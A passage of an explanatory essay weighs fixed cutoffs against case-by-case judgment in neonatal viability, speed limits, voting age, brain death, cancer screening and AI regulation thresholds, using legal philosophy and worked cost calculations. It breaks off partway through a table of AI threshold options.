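# Bright Lines on Gradual Change: Fixed Cutoffs in Medicine, Law and AI Policy

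## What a bright line is and why institutions draw them

A bright line is a rule that attaches a legal or practical consequence to crossing a stated, checkable cutoff, such as a speed limit or voting age. Institutions often draw these lines across things that change gradually, so two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides.

The British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM), a professional body, draws a bright line in *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026). It advises doctors not to offer treatment aimed at survival to any baby born before 22 weeks and 0 days of pregnancy. A baby born at 21 weeks and 6 days therefore receives care for comfort only. For a baby born a day later, doctors assess the risks, and if these are not too high, they and the parents may choose intensive care. Doctors still judge the risks too high for many babies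 born at 22 weeks. One more day in the womb changes a baby very little, and the count may be wrong by more than a day. The early ultrasound scan that dates a pregnancy is accurate to within five days in 95% of cases, so a baby recorded as 21 weeks and 6 days may be older than one recorded as 22 weeks.

Institutions use the same kind of line to decide when a patient whose brain has stopped working counts as dead, when a teenager may vote, and which artificial intelligence (AI) models are subject to special regulation.

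### A highway with and without a number

In the mid-1990s Montana regulated daytime speed on its highways without a numerical limit. The statute, Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the vehicle's brakes and weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead. Lawyers call a norm like this a standard. A police officer, judge or jury decides what a word like "reasonable" or "competent" means in each case, after the fact.

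In March 1996 a Montana patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, and Stanko's sports car was nearly new, but the road was also narrow and hilly, with curves, occasional frost heaves and no shoulders. Two juries convicted him. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction and struck down the speed provision as too vague to satisfy due process. The officer had offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable, and the state's attorney general could not give a number when the judges pressed him for one. He conceded that the roughly 190 officers on the road had no specific guidelines and that each enforced the law on individual judgment. The statute listed factors but gave them no weights, so a motorist could not work out a reasonable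 speed in advance even with all the facts.

Support for a fixed limit had already grown by then, after 265 people died on Montana's roads in 1997. The 1998 ruling removed the alternative. In 1999, the top speed on the state's interstate highways became 75 miles per hour, day and night, as Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

Highway legislators care about the danger a driver creates, which is the target quality. No instrument measures that danger directly, so the 1999 law uses speed as a proxy, something measured in its place. Because speed does not always match danger, the limit makes two kinds of error. Over-inclusion occurs when it catches a driver who creates little danger, such as a careful one doing 85 in a sound car on an empty, dry interstate. Under-inclusion occurs when it misses a dangerous driver, such as one with worn brakes doing 70 on ice. Legislators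 usually deal with under-inclusion by keeping a standard alongside the numerical limit, and the Montana judges took care to leave the state's separate offences of reckless and careless driving intact.

Legal scholars have argued for decades over the choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Wilson (1995), in *Surveying the Forms of Doctrine on the Bright Line-Balancing Test Continuum*, objected to a simple two-way division because courts constantly use hybrids, such as rules with exceptions, "escape hatches" and lists of factors. BAPM's guidance is a hybrid, with a fixed floor at 22 weeks and individual assessment above it.

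### Vagueness and uncertainty

Two different problems make a boundary hard to place. The first is uncertainty, where there is a fact but people cannot observe it. Evidence can resolve this, at least in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a murder inquiry in which the suspect has an identical twin. The question of which twin did it always had an answer, but detectives couldn't find it until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

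Vagueness is the other problem. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no inquiry could settle, because nothing in the meaning of the word, or in the world, fixes where it stops applying. The classic demonstration is the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek for "heap" and is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The same encyclopedia entry runs it on the word "child":

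1. A human being who is one day old is a child.
2. For every number *n*, if a human being who is *n* days old is a child, then so is one who is *n* + 1 days old.
3. Therefore a human being who is 36,500 days old is a child.

The first premise is plainly true, and the second looks safe because one day seems too short to end anybody's childhood. But applying the second premise 36,499 times leads, by ordinary mathematical induction, to the conclusion that a person about a hundred years old is a child. The second premise must therefore be rejected. In classical logic, if it is false, there is some number *n* such that a person is a child at *n* days and no longer a child at *n* + 1, and hardly anyone believes that childhood ends overnight.

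The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) surveys the main competing solutions to the paradox. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each of these ways gives childhood a last day, so it is true that there is one, but no particular day is the last on all of them. Degree theorists hold that the sentence "she is a child" becomes gradually less true. Diana Raffman holds that there are many equally permissible places to stop applying a vague word.

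If the epistemicists are right, vagueness is itself a form of ignorance, and it differs from uncertainty only in that inquiry cannot remove it. Marmor (2018), in *Varieties of Vagueness in the Law*, thinks the choice of theory probably makes little difference to law, though he notes that Scott Soames sees some support for the non-epistemic views in legal practice. On any of these theories, a legislature will not discover the day on which childhood ends by commissioning more research.

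The paradox does not apply to cutoffs set by law. If a statute sets the voting age at 18, the second premise becomes "If a person is too young to vote today, that person will be too young tomorrow." This is true on every day of a young person's life except the day before their eighteenth birthday, when it fails because legislators chose that cutoff. Nor does the paradox show that the difference between children and adults is unreal, since the argument is puzzling only because its conclusion is clearly false.

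It does show that the number cannot come from the target quality alone. Nobody discovered that maturity begins at 18. The *Vagueness* entry points out that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it. Whoever uses the word that way is stipulating a meaning for a special purpose. The sensible test of a stipulation is whether it is simple, useful and reasonably faithful to existing usage, not whether it is true. A voting age of 17 or 19 would pass that test about as well as 18 does, but an age of 3 or 60 would fail because it would cut through clear cases and leave all the borderline ones on one side.

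Standards are vulnerable to the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of a rule against careless driving, assuming that it is careless to drive on bald tires. A new tire is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tire bald, so no tire ever goes bald and nobody ever breaks the rule. Legislators seldom write words like "bald" into statutes. They either prescribe a tread depth or use an abstract evaluative term such as "careless". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin claimed that such abstract terms are not vague, because they direct people to work out a theory of the care that drivers owe each other, and the theory will draw whatever line a case needs. The entry replies, persuasively, that a theory on which one molecule of rubber separated careful from careless driving would be a bad theory, so abstract standards remain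 vague in the philosophers' sense.

### Which problem each case involves

Legal ages mostly deal with the vagueness of maturity. A birth certificate establishes a person's age almost perfectly, but even if a psychologist knew everything about a 17-year-old's judgment and self-control, there might still be no answer to whether the 17-year-old was mature. There is also uncertainty, because election officials don't examine anyone's judgment. Marmor's modest defence of age as a proxy is that age is the dominant dimension of maturity, though not the only one, and that a cutoff based on it oversimplifies but is not a gross mistake.

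Viability, by contrast, involves more uncertainty about facts than vagueness. Whether a particular baby would survive intensive care is a matter of fact, but nobody knows it at birth. Doctors use gestational age as a proxy, which has its own error. The vagueness lies in judging when an outcome is bad enough, or unlikely enough, to rule treatment out. BAPM advises withholding survival-focused treatment where the chance of death or severe impairment exceeds 90%, but no fact about babies makes 90% the right threshold rather than 88%.

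Brain death involves both uncertainty about the facts and vagueness. Doctors at the bedside can test a brain only from outside, so they may be uncertain whether any function remains. Even if they knew exactly which cells still worked, it could still be unclear how much has to stop before the patient is dead. Part of the disagreement goes beyond vagueness, because people hold rival ideas of what death is. Most American states base their law on the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model statute under which the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, counts as death.

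The main difficulty with AI models is uncertainty. There is a fact about what a model can do, but testers may fail to discover it. The European Union's AI Act therefore relies in part on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers also set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. Even if tests improve, how much danger is too much will remain vague.

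These problems have different remedies. A more accurate scan or a better test reduces uncertainty and may justify a different proxy. No measurement removes vagueness, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line.

### Why the answer has to be yes or no

People's judgments of gradual things tend to be gradual too. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with a chart for the word "tall". One line is a step, where every man above a fixed height counts as tall and every man below it does not. The other is an S-shaped curve showing the probability that a man's height exceeds a variable threshold, which is normally distributed with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. On this curve, a man has about a 16% chance of counting as tall at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and about 84% at 185 cm.

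Institutions mostly have to make yes-or-no decisions, even about things that change gradually. A medical team starts intensive care or does not, a hospital issues a death certificate or does not, and an official gives a teenager a ballot or refuses. A developer needs to know whether a regulation applies to its model before it can comply. Institutions can sometimes grade their response, for example by raising fines with speed or sorting AI models into tiers. But each tier adds a boundary, and even when fines rise with speed, an officer has to decide whether to pull the car over.

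This is the basis of an old reply to the complaint that cutoffs are arbitrary. An institution must draw a line somewhere, even though it doesn't have to draw it at any particular point. The lack of a relevant difference between a person one day short of 18 and a person who turned 18 this morning shows only that the line didn't have to fall exactly there. Raffman makes a parallel point about ordinary speech. Someone who works down a series of ages from 90 to 50, saying "old" each time, has to stop before the end. If one speaker stops at 70 and another at 65, both stopping places are arbitrary, and neither speaker can accuse the other of a mistake. A legislature, unlike an ordinary speaker, has the authority to impose its choice on others, so a driver who would have picked a different permissible cutoff can be fined for acting on it.

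*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It adds that policymakers need ways to revise the numbers and, if necessary, replace the metric.

The reply cannot justify a line drawn through clear cases or one that rests on a poor proxy. It also doesn't show that the line should be bright, since Montana's juries gave yes-or-no answers too, by applying a standard to each driver. The Montana judges gave two reasons for announcing a number: people should be able to know in advance what will get them punished, and the answer should not depend on which officer is on duty. Marmor adds that the vaguer a regulation is, the more it favours large corporations and other frequent litigants, who have the information to predict what courts will do.

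These reasons are strong for criminal penalties and weaker elsewhere, and some legal philosophers think people overrate them. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that the rule of law does not always demand determinacy, using as a test case an Ohio statute on "reasonable" speed that reached the courts in 1917. Such a statute still instructs drivers to watch the road and slow down when conditions get worse, while a driver who watches only the number on the sign may do neither.

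### The four cases side by side

AI has two rows because legislators and developers use different proxies for the same danger.

| Case | Target quality | Proxy | Current cutoff | Who sets it | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability (United Kingdom) | The baby's chance of surviving without severe impairment | Weeks and days of gestation | 22 weeks and 0 days | BAPM, as professional guidance | Doctors may offer survival-focused care if the baby's other risks allow it |
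| Brain death (United States) | Loss of brain function, as the mark of death | Bedside tests for coma, brainstem reflexes and breathing | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain | State legislatures define death; medical societies write the tests | The patient is legally dead, and doctors may end life support |
| Legal ages (voting, United States) | Maturity of judgment | Age in years | 18 | The Twenty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars any higher age | The citizen may vote |
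| AI: training compute (European Union) | How dangerous the model is | Operations used in training | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | EU legislators, in the AI Act | A rebuttable presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| AI: capability thresholds | How dangerous the model is | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Differs between developers | Each developer, in its own safety policy | The developer must add safeguards or stop |

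## When a fixed cutoff beats case-by-case judgment

Under Montana's old speed law, every officer, lawyer and jury had to work out what "reasonable and proper" meant in each case. Choosing a number would also have taken work, but legislators would have had to do it only once. Kaplow builds his economic analysis on this trade-off. A rule usually takes more work to create than a standard, because somebody has to study the problem and settle the answer in advance, but it usually takes less work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges what they did.

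### Counting the costs

Let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *c*ₛ the cost of deciding one case under the standard, and *c*ᵣ the cost of deciding one under the rule. Over *n* cases, the standard costs *n* × *c*ₛ and the rule costs *F* + *n* × *c*ᵣ. The two totals are equal when

*n* = *F* / (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵣ)

and the rule is cheaper for any larger number of cases.

Suppose a state spends an extra $600,000 on research, hearings and drafting to replace a standard with a numerical rule. Each case then costs $500 to decide instead of $2,000, so the state breaks even after 600,000 / 1,500 = 400 cases. That takes four years if the courts hear 100 such cases a year, but 40 years if they hear 10, and by then the legislature will probably have had to rewrite the rule.

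Most people who need to know what a law requires never go to court, so savings on court cases are only part of the total. Suppose 3,000 people a year each save $50 on legal advice because they can read the number themselves, for a total of $150,000 a year. Adding the $15,000 saved on ten court cases, the payback period falls from 40 years to less than four. Kaplow adds that people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to obey it. That benefit depends on people looking up the rule.

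The formula assumes that the cases are alike enough for one number to suit them all. If they are not, legislators can add detail, such as separate speed limits for trucks, night driving and mountain roads, but each addition raises *F* and makes the rule slower to apply. Kaplow treats the choice of how much detail to include as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can be detailed, and a judge can apply a standard crudely by looking at one or two facts. Much of the over-inclusion and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from simplicity.

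### Counting the mistakes

A procedure that takes fewer resources may still be worse if it gets more cases wrong. A cutoff produces mistakes because it relies on a proxy that only roughly tracks what matters. People who judge case by case make mistakes because they are inconsistent (noise), lean in one direction (bias), or lack information.

Suppose a harbour authority licenses 1,000 fishing boats, of which 200 are unsafe, though nobody knows which. It could refuse a licence to every boat more than 30 years old. If 240 boats are that old and 140 of those are unsafe, the authority would refuse 100 safe boats and license 60 unsafe ones, for a total of 160 mistakes. Alternatively, it could send inspectors, who pass a quarter of the unsafe boats and fail a fifth of the safe ones. It would then license 50 unsafe boats and refuse 160 safe ones, for a total of 210 mistakes. The age limit results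 in fewer mistakes, even though a boat's age is a crude guide to its safety.

| Method | Safe boats refused | Unsafe boats licensed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 30 years | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Inspectors who fail 20% of safe boats | 160 | 50 | 210 |
| Inspectors who fail 10% of safe boats | 80 | 50 | 130 |

The last row changes only the share of safe boats that inspectors fail, which a better hull scanner lowers to 10%. Inspection then makes 30 fewer mistakes than the age limit. But if an inspection costs $400 and reading a registration document costs $10, inspecting the whole fleet costs an extra $390,000, or $13,000 for each mistake avoided.

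These totals give every mistake the same weight, though mistakes are rarely equally bad. Compared with the age limit, the original inspectors refuse 60 more safe boats but license 10 fewer unsafe ones. If licensing an unsafe boat is more than six times as bad as refusing a safe one, the original inspectors are the better choice.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have been testing experts against fixed procedures since the 1940s. In "clinical" prediction, an expert forms a judgment from the information. In "mechanical" prediction, a formula combines it the same way every time. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and concluded that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the expert.

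In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, made by formula, were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the expert was substantially better in 6% to 16%. The choice of method made little difference in about half of the studies, but the formula is still preferable in those cases if it costs less to use.

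Hiring and university admissions are closer to the decisions that institutions make with cutoffs. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. With one partial exception, it included only comparisons in which the expert had all the information used in the formula, and often more. It measured success by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

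| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Most of the samples were small, and a formula tends to fit the data used to design it better than new data. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts were not more accurate on average for any outcome. They were more accurate in some individual comparisons, including one sample of 38 students in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

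People seem to be good at collecting information but less good at combining it. Kuncel and colleagues attribute the experts' poor performance partly to inconsistency. An assessor may give past achievements great weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these adjustments usually make the predictions worse. Researchers can estimate the average weights an expert uses, put them into an equation, and get better predictions than the expert's.

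Experts also disagree with each other. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), compared how often American asylum adjudicators granted claims from applicants of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences in the strength of the claims each judge heard could hardly explain a gap that wide.

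These findings support bright lines less than they may appear to. The formulas in the hiring studies usually combined several measures, such as test scores, interview ratings and work exercises, while most legal and medical cutoffs use a single proxy. A judge who does worse than a formula with six inputs might still do better than a cutoff based on age alone. An institution that wants to apply this research could set its fixed cutoff on a score that combines several measures, including some rated by experts.

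The studies also need an outcome to check predictions against. An employer can find out whether a new employee performed well, and a hospital can find out whether a baby survived, but nobody can check whether a particular 18-year-old was mature enough to vote. The research therefore applies to uncertainty about facts and is much less useful when the problem is vagueness.

### Who gets to decide

Some legal philosophers defend rules on grounds that have little to do with cost. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) defines a rule as an entrenched generalisation, meaning one that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. Suppose a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" sign. If the manager considers its purpose each time and admits any dog that will cause no trouble, the sign is only a rule of thumb. It is a rule to the extent that the manager turns away even a well-behaved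 guide dog because it is a dog.

Schauer sees rules mainly as a way to allocate power. He imagines a police officer who believes that electronic surveillance without a court order would lead to the conviction of a dangerous criminal, in a case outside the law's exceptions. The officer may be right, but Schauer would still be reluctant to let officers make that exception, because officers who may depart from a rule whenever they think it is mistaken will sometimes be wrong. The harm from following the rule when it gives the wrong result has to be weighed against the harm officials would do without it.

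He gives a different reason for stopping Congress from raising the minimum age for senators from 30 to 35, one that does not depend on who would make fewer mistakes. Even if 35 were a better test of maturity, Congress has no authority to revise the Constitution by itself.

Schauer's case for rules has limits, most of which he acknowledges. It does not show that the people who write a rule have better judgment than the people who apply it, and he accepts that comparing errors can favor either rules or case-by-case judgment. His case also requires that different people write and apply the rules. Where one decision-maker does both, Schauer thinks rules have "little or no role to play". An AI developer that writes its own capability threshold, runs the tests and can amend the policy is close to that position, unless someone outside the company can hold it to what it wrote.

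Predictability is a more familiar argument for fixed cutoffs, but Schauer thinks it is often overstated. Knowing a cutoff in advance helps only if someone can act on it. A driver who knows the speed limit can slow down, and a company can budget for a regulation before it builds. A baby has no control over whether it is born before BAPM's 22-week floor, though a hospital may be able to plan the mother's transfer around it.

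Schauer holds that American judges treat rules as strong presumptions. They follow a rule to a result they think slightly wrong, but set it aside if the result would be extremely wrong. Radin (1991), in *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases*, disputes that rules can allocate power reliably, because on Schauer's account they would constrain judges best when little is at stake. Judges would enforce a speed limit they disagreed with, but would keep remaking rules about the death penalty or the taking of private property. The people who write rules presumably care most about errors in those serious cases.

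She also points out that when a judge follows a rule and agrees with the result, an observer cannot tell whether the rule had any effect.

Schauer concedes that the cases are trivial "in one sense", but replies that they can matter a great deal to the parties and that they include high-stakes cases in which the other considerations are evenly balanced. Neither scholar offers data. If Radin is right, we should expect doctors to depart from a viability limit more often than election officials depart from the voting age, because a doctor who follows the limit may let a baby die.

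The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised further objections in *Problems with Rules* (1995). Circumstances change, so a rule that worked when legislators wrote it may later produce absurd results. People can also comply with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Finally, rules can lead officials to use discretion in secret. For example, a patrol officer who thinks a speed limit is too low can let fast drivers go without explaining the decision to anyone. This last objection is serious for Schauer because officials may keep the power that a rule was supposed to take away, and use it where nobody can review it.

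### Nearly identical cases

Under a fixed cutoff, a single day can decide whether a baby may receive intensive care, which people often call unfair. A standard would not remove this kind of unfairness, because doctors would still have to treat or not treat. Different doctors would draw the line at different points, so it would vary by hospital or shift, much as the chance of asylum in Miami varied by courtroom. A fixed cutoff sets one public line, so people can at least see it and argue about it.

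That answers the complaint about cases near the line. A rule is also unfair far from the line, because it treats very different cases alike. The harbour authority's age limit takes licences from 100 safe boats as well as 140 dangerous ones, and some of the safe boats may be 50 years old. The limit treats boats of the same age equally, but the owner of a safe old boat has good reason to object, because what matters is whether the boat is safe.

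### Pressure and gradual erosion

A fixed line can also help an institution resist pressure to give way a little at a time. A hospital committee with no fixed limit might agree to treat any baby only one day younger than the youngest it has accepted before, reasoning, as in the sorites paradox, that one day makes so little difference. After 14 such requests, it would be accepting babies two weeks younger than before without ever having decided that a two-week reduction was justified.

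A published number can stop this because it stands out from the numbers around it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who cannot communicate can coordinate by choosing a conspicuous option, now often called a Schelling point. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. Similarly, everyone on a hospital committee knows that the published limit is 22 weeks and 0 days, even if they disagree about the ideal one. Once the committee accepts a baby at 21 weeks and 6 days, it has no equally obvious place to stop.

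Resisting pressure for exceptions is valuable only if those exceptions would usually be bad. A committee that makes no exceptions will refuse one even for the unusual baby whose prospects are good. A conspicuous number can also be a bad choice of cutoff, and the more firmly people have settled on it, the harder it is to correct.

Precommitment is stronger than a Schelling point because the institution decides before the pressure arrives and sets up a penalty for changing its mind later. Publishing a cutoff does this only if ignoring the cutoff would harm the institution, for instance through a lawsuit or a loss of reputation.

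### When a large firm can move first

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses a case where precommitment matters. Holding more capital makes the financial system safer, but a regulator wants banks to do so only if the public benefit exceeds the cost to the banks. Each bank knows its own cost, but the regulator does not. The regulator must set the same requirement for every bank.

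Under a rule, the regulator announces the requirement first, using its best estimate of the banks' costs. Under a standard such as "due care", the banks choose their capital levels first. The regulator infers their costs from those choices and then decides how much capital is enough. Any bank that falls short has to raise its level and pay an extra adjustment cost.

A standard lets a large bank manipulate the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a higher capital level would cost one dominant bank $10 million and benefit the public by $50 million, but that switching to it later would cost an extra $45 million. If the bank starts at the low level, forcing it to switch would produce a net loss of $5 million (50 − 10 − 45). A regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't require the switch, even if it knows the bank could have complied cheaply at the start. The bank can foresee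 this, so it starts low. Under a rule, the regulator sets the higher level first, the bank complies from the beginning, and the net gain is $40 million.

The rule works here only if the bank believes that the regulator will enforce it. If the bank defied the rule, the regulator would face the same choice as before, in which enforcement does more harm than good. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator would enforce the rule anyway, because backing down from an announced requirement may damage the regulator. Without the prospect of such damage, announcing a number would not commit the regulator to enforcing it.

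When there are many small banks, no single bank can influence the outcome, and a standard can do better than a rule. Low-cost banks raise their capital in anticipation while high-cost banks wait, so the regulator learns roughly how many there are of each. In one numerical example, the regulator initially considers every share of low-cost banks equally likely. The best rule then produces no net benefit, while the standard produces 0.076 per bank, on a scale where the public benefit from one bank's extra capital is 0.5. If the regulator already has a better idea of the share, it has less to learn, and the standard's advantage falls to 0.046.

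This works only if adjusting costs no more than a low-cost bank would pay to comply. Otherwise, all the banks make the same first move and the regulator learns nothing.

At intermediate adjustment costs, a standard can be better even for a single large bank, so the results don't simply favor rules for large firms and standards for small ones. The bank starts at the high level of care and pays to step down only if its costs are high. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest a hybrid, in which a rule first excludes the lowest level of care and a standard later settles how much more to require. BAPM's guidance has a similar structure, but for medical reasons.

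### Conditions that favour each form

Viability limits, brain death criteria, legal ages and AI thresholds differ in how many of the following conditions they meet. A fixed cutoff is likely to do better when:

- Many similar decisions will arise before the rule needs rewriting, including decisions by people who only want to know where they stand.
- People can learn the number in advance and change their plans because of it.
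- The proxy tracks the target quality closely, or different judges reach very different answers on the same facts.
- The people who decide individual cases face pressure to give way, and somebody else controls the rule.
- A large firm could otherwise act first and make a strict requirement too expensive to impose.

Case-by-case judgment is likely to do better when:

- The decision-maker can observe the target quality, or has good evidence of it that the proxy leaves out.
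- Cases are rare, or differ in ways that a short rule cannot capture.
- The cutoff produces more of the worst kind of mistake, even if it produces fewer mistakes in total.
- The facts change faster than anyone can amend the rule.
- The stakes in each case are so high that officials or doctors will override the rule when they dislike the result.
- Many small firms hold information that the regulator needs, and they can adjust cheaply once it decides.

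## Choosing the number and how strictly it binds

An institution that adopts a fixed cutoff still has to choose the number. Any cutoff will produce some false alarms, where the institution acts without need, and some misses, where it fails to act on a case that needed it. Moving the cutoff to reduce one increases the other, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

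Consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients who each have probability *p* of having a disease. Let C_fa be the cost of treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) and C_miss the cost of leaving a sick one untreated. Treating all of these patients costs (1 − *p*) × C_fa per patient on average, because a share 1 − *p* of them are healthy. Treating none of them costs *p* × C_miss. Treatment is the better choice when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which rearranges to

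*p* ≥ C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended it to cases where a doctor can order another test before deciding.

The threshold depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten men who each have a 10% risk, the doctor would consider biopsying everyone, which means nine unnecessary biopsies on average, as bad as biopsying no one, which means one missed cancer on average.

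The complaint that a cutoff treats nearly identical people differently is weaker when the line is in the right place. People close to it then lose little on average by falling on one side instead of the other, though an individual may lose a great deal.

Different decisions call for very different thresholds. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. Criminal convictions also call for a high threshold. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

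The threshold also falls as the treatment improves. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. It is worth taking only for someone whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because at that risk the drug prevents a heart attack in 1% of people, which matches the rate of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the minimum risk would be 5%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds the patient's own values to this calculation. A patient who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack should have a threshold twice as high.

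They also note that doctors have not used the original model much, because its thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors do. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is also no agreed way to find the cost ratio. Setting the ratio is harder outside medicine. A patient who weighs a biopsy against a missed cancer would bear the harm of either, but when a regulator sets a safety cutoff, companies pay for the false alarms and the public suffers from the misses, so setting the ratio becomes a political decision about how much weight to give each group's losses.

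### From a probability to a reading

Officials and doctors usually have a measurement rather than a probability, so to place the cutoff they need to know how often the bad outcome occurs at each reading.

Many countries screen for bowel cancer with the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), a home kit that measures traces of blood in stool, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram (µg/g). People with readings above the cutoff go on to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Ola, Seum and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs*, studied 7,398 people in Germany who all had a colonoscopy whatever their reading, which also revealed the cancers that each cutoff would have missed. There were 54 cancers. The counts below are calculated from the study's published rates and may be off by a few people. The last two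 columns add up the mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed cancer as 9 in one column and 100 in the other.

| Cutoff (µg/g) | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 9 | Total cost, miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 2 | 1,058 | 1,076 | 1,258 |
| 20 | 48 | 6 | 603 | 657 | **1,203** |
| 40 | 44 | 10 | 378 | 468 | 1,378 |
| 80 | 41 | 13 | 233 | **350** | 1,533 |
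| 120 | 30 | 24 | 165 | 381 | 2,565 |

At a ratio of nine to one, the best of these cutoffs is 80. Lowering the cutoff from 120 to 80 sends 79 more people for a colonoscopy and finds 11 more cancers, a rate of 14%, which is above the 10% threshold. Lowering it again to 40 sends another 148 people but finds only 3 more cancers, a rate of 2%. At a hundred to one, the best cutoff is 20.

The 10% threshold has to apply to people at the cutoff, not to the average of everyone above it. With a cutoff of 40, about 10% of all the people who test positive have cancer, but that average includes people with very high readings. Among the people the lower cutoff adds, the rate is 2%.

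The table counts every colonoscopy that finds no cancer as a false alarm, although some find polyps that doctors can remove before they turn into cancer. That matters for England, which began lowering its cutoff from 120 to 80 in 2026. Modelling cited in the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) predicts that screening at the lower cutoff will find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps a year. The change will require about 34,000 more colonoscopies, according to Newswav's *NHS bowel cancer screening shake-up in a bid to catch cases earlier*.

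On these figures, only 2% of the extra colonoscopies will find a cancer, so cancer alone justifies the change only if a miss is at least about 50 times as bad as an unneeded colonoscopy. If a high-risk polyp counts as much as a cancer, the yield rises to 8% and a ratio of about 12 is enough. The German rate was much higher, at 14%, but it is based on only 11 cancers. England also screens the same people every two years, which probably leaves fewer cancers to find. A cutoff that suits one population may therefore be wrong for another, even if both weigh the mistakes the same way.

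For the same reason, one test can need several cutoffs. According to RCGP Learning, the education service of Britain's family doctors, English guidance suggests urgent referral at 10 µg/g, rather than 80 or 120, for patients who already have symptoms. At any given reading, someone with symptoms is more likely to have cancer than someone without them.

Capacity also affects the number. Ola and colleagues observe that many countries choose high cutoffs because they cannot offer enough colonoscopies. This fits the cost formula, since a false alarm does more harm if it delays somebody else's examination. The UK committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, but England will not finish the change until March 2028 because screening centres need time to recruit staff.

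### Choosing what to measure

These calculations start from a proxy that has already been chosen, but in new fields such as AI, policymakers have to choose the proxy too. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure, and divide the options for AI into four kinds.

| What the threshold measures | Example from existing or proposed law | When an AI developer would know the result |
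|---|---|---|
| The company | US firms with 10 or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | At any time |
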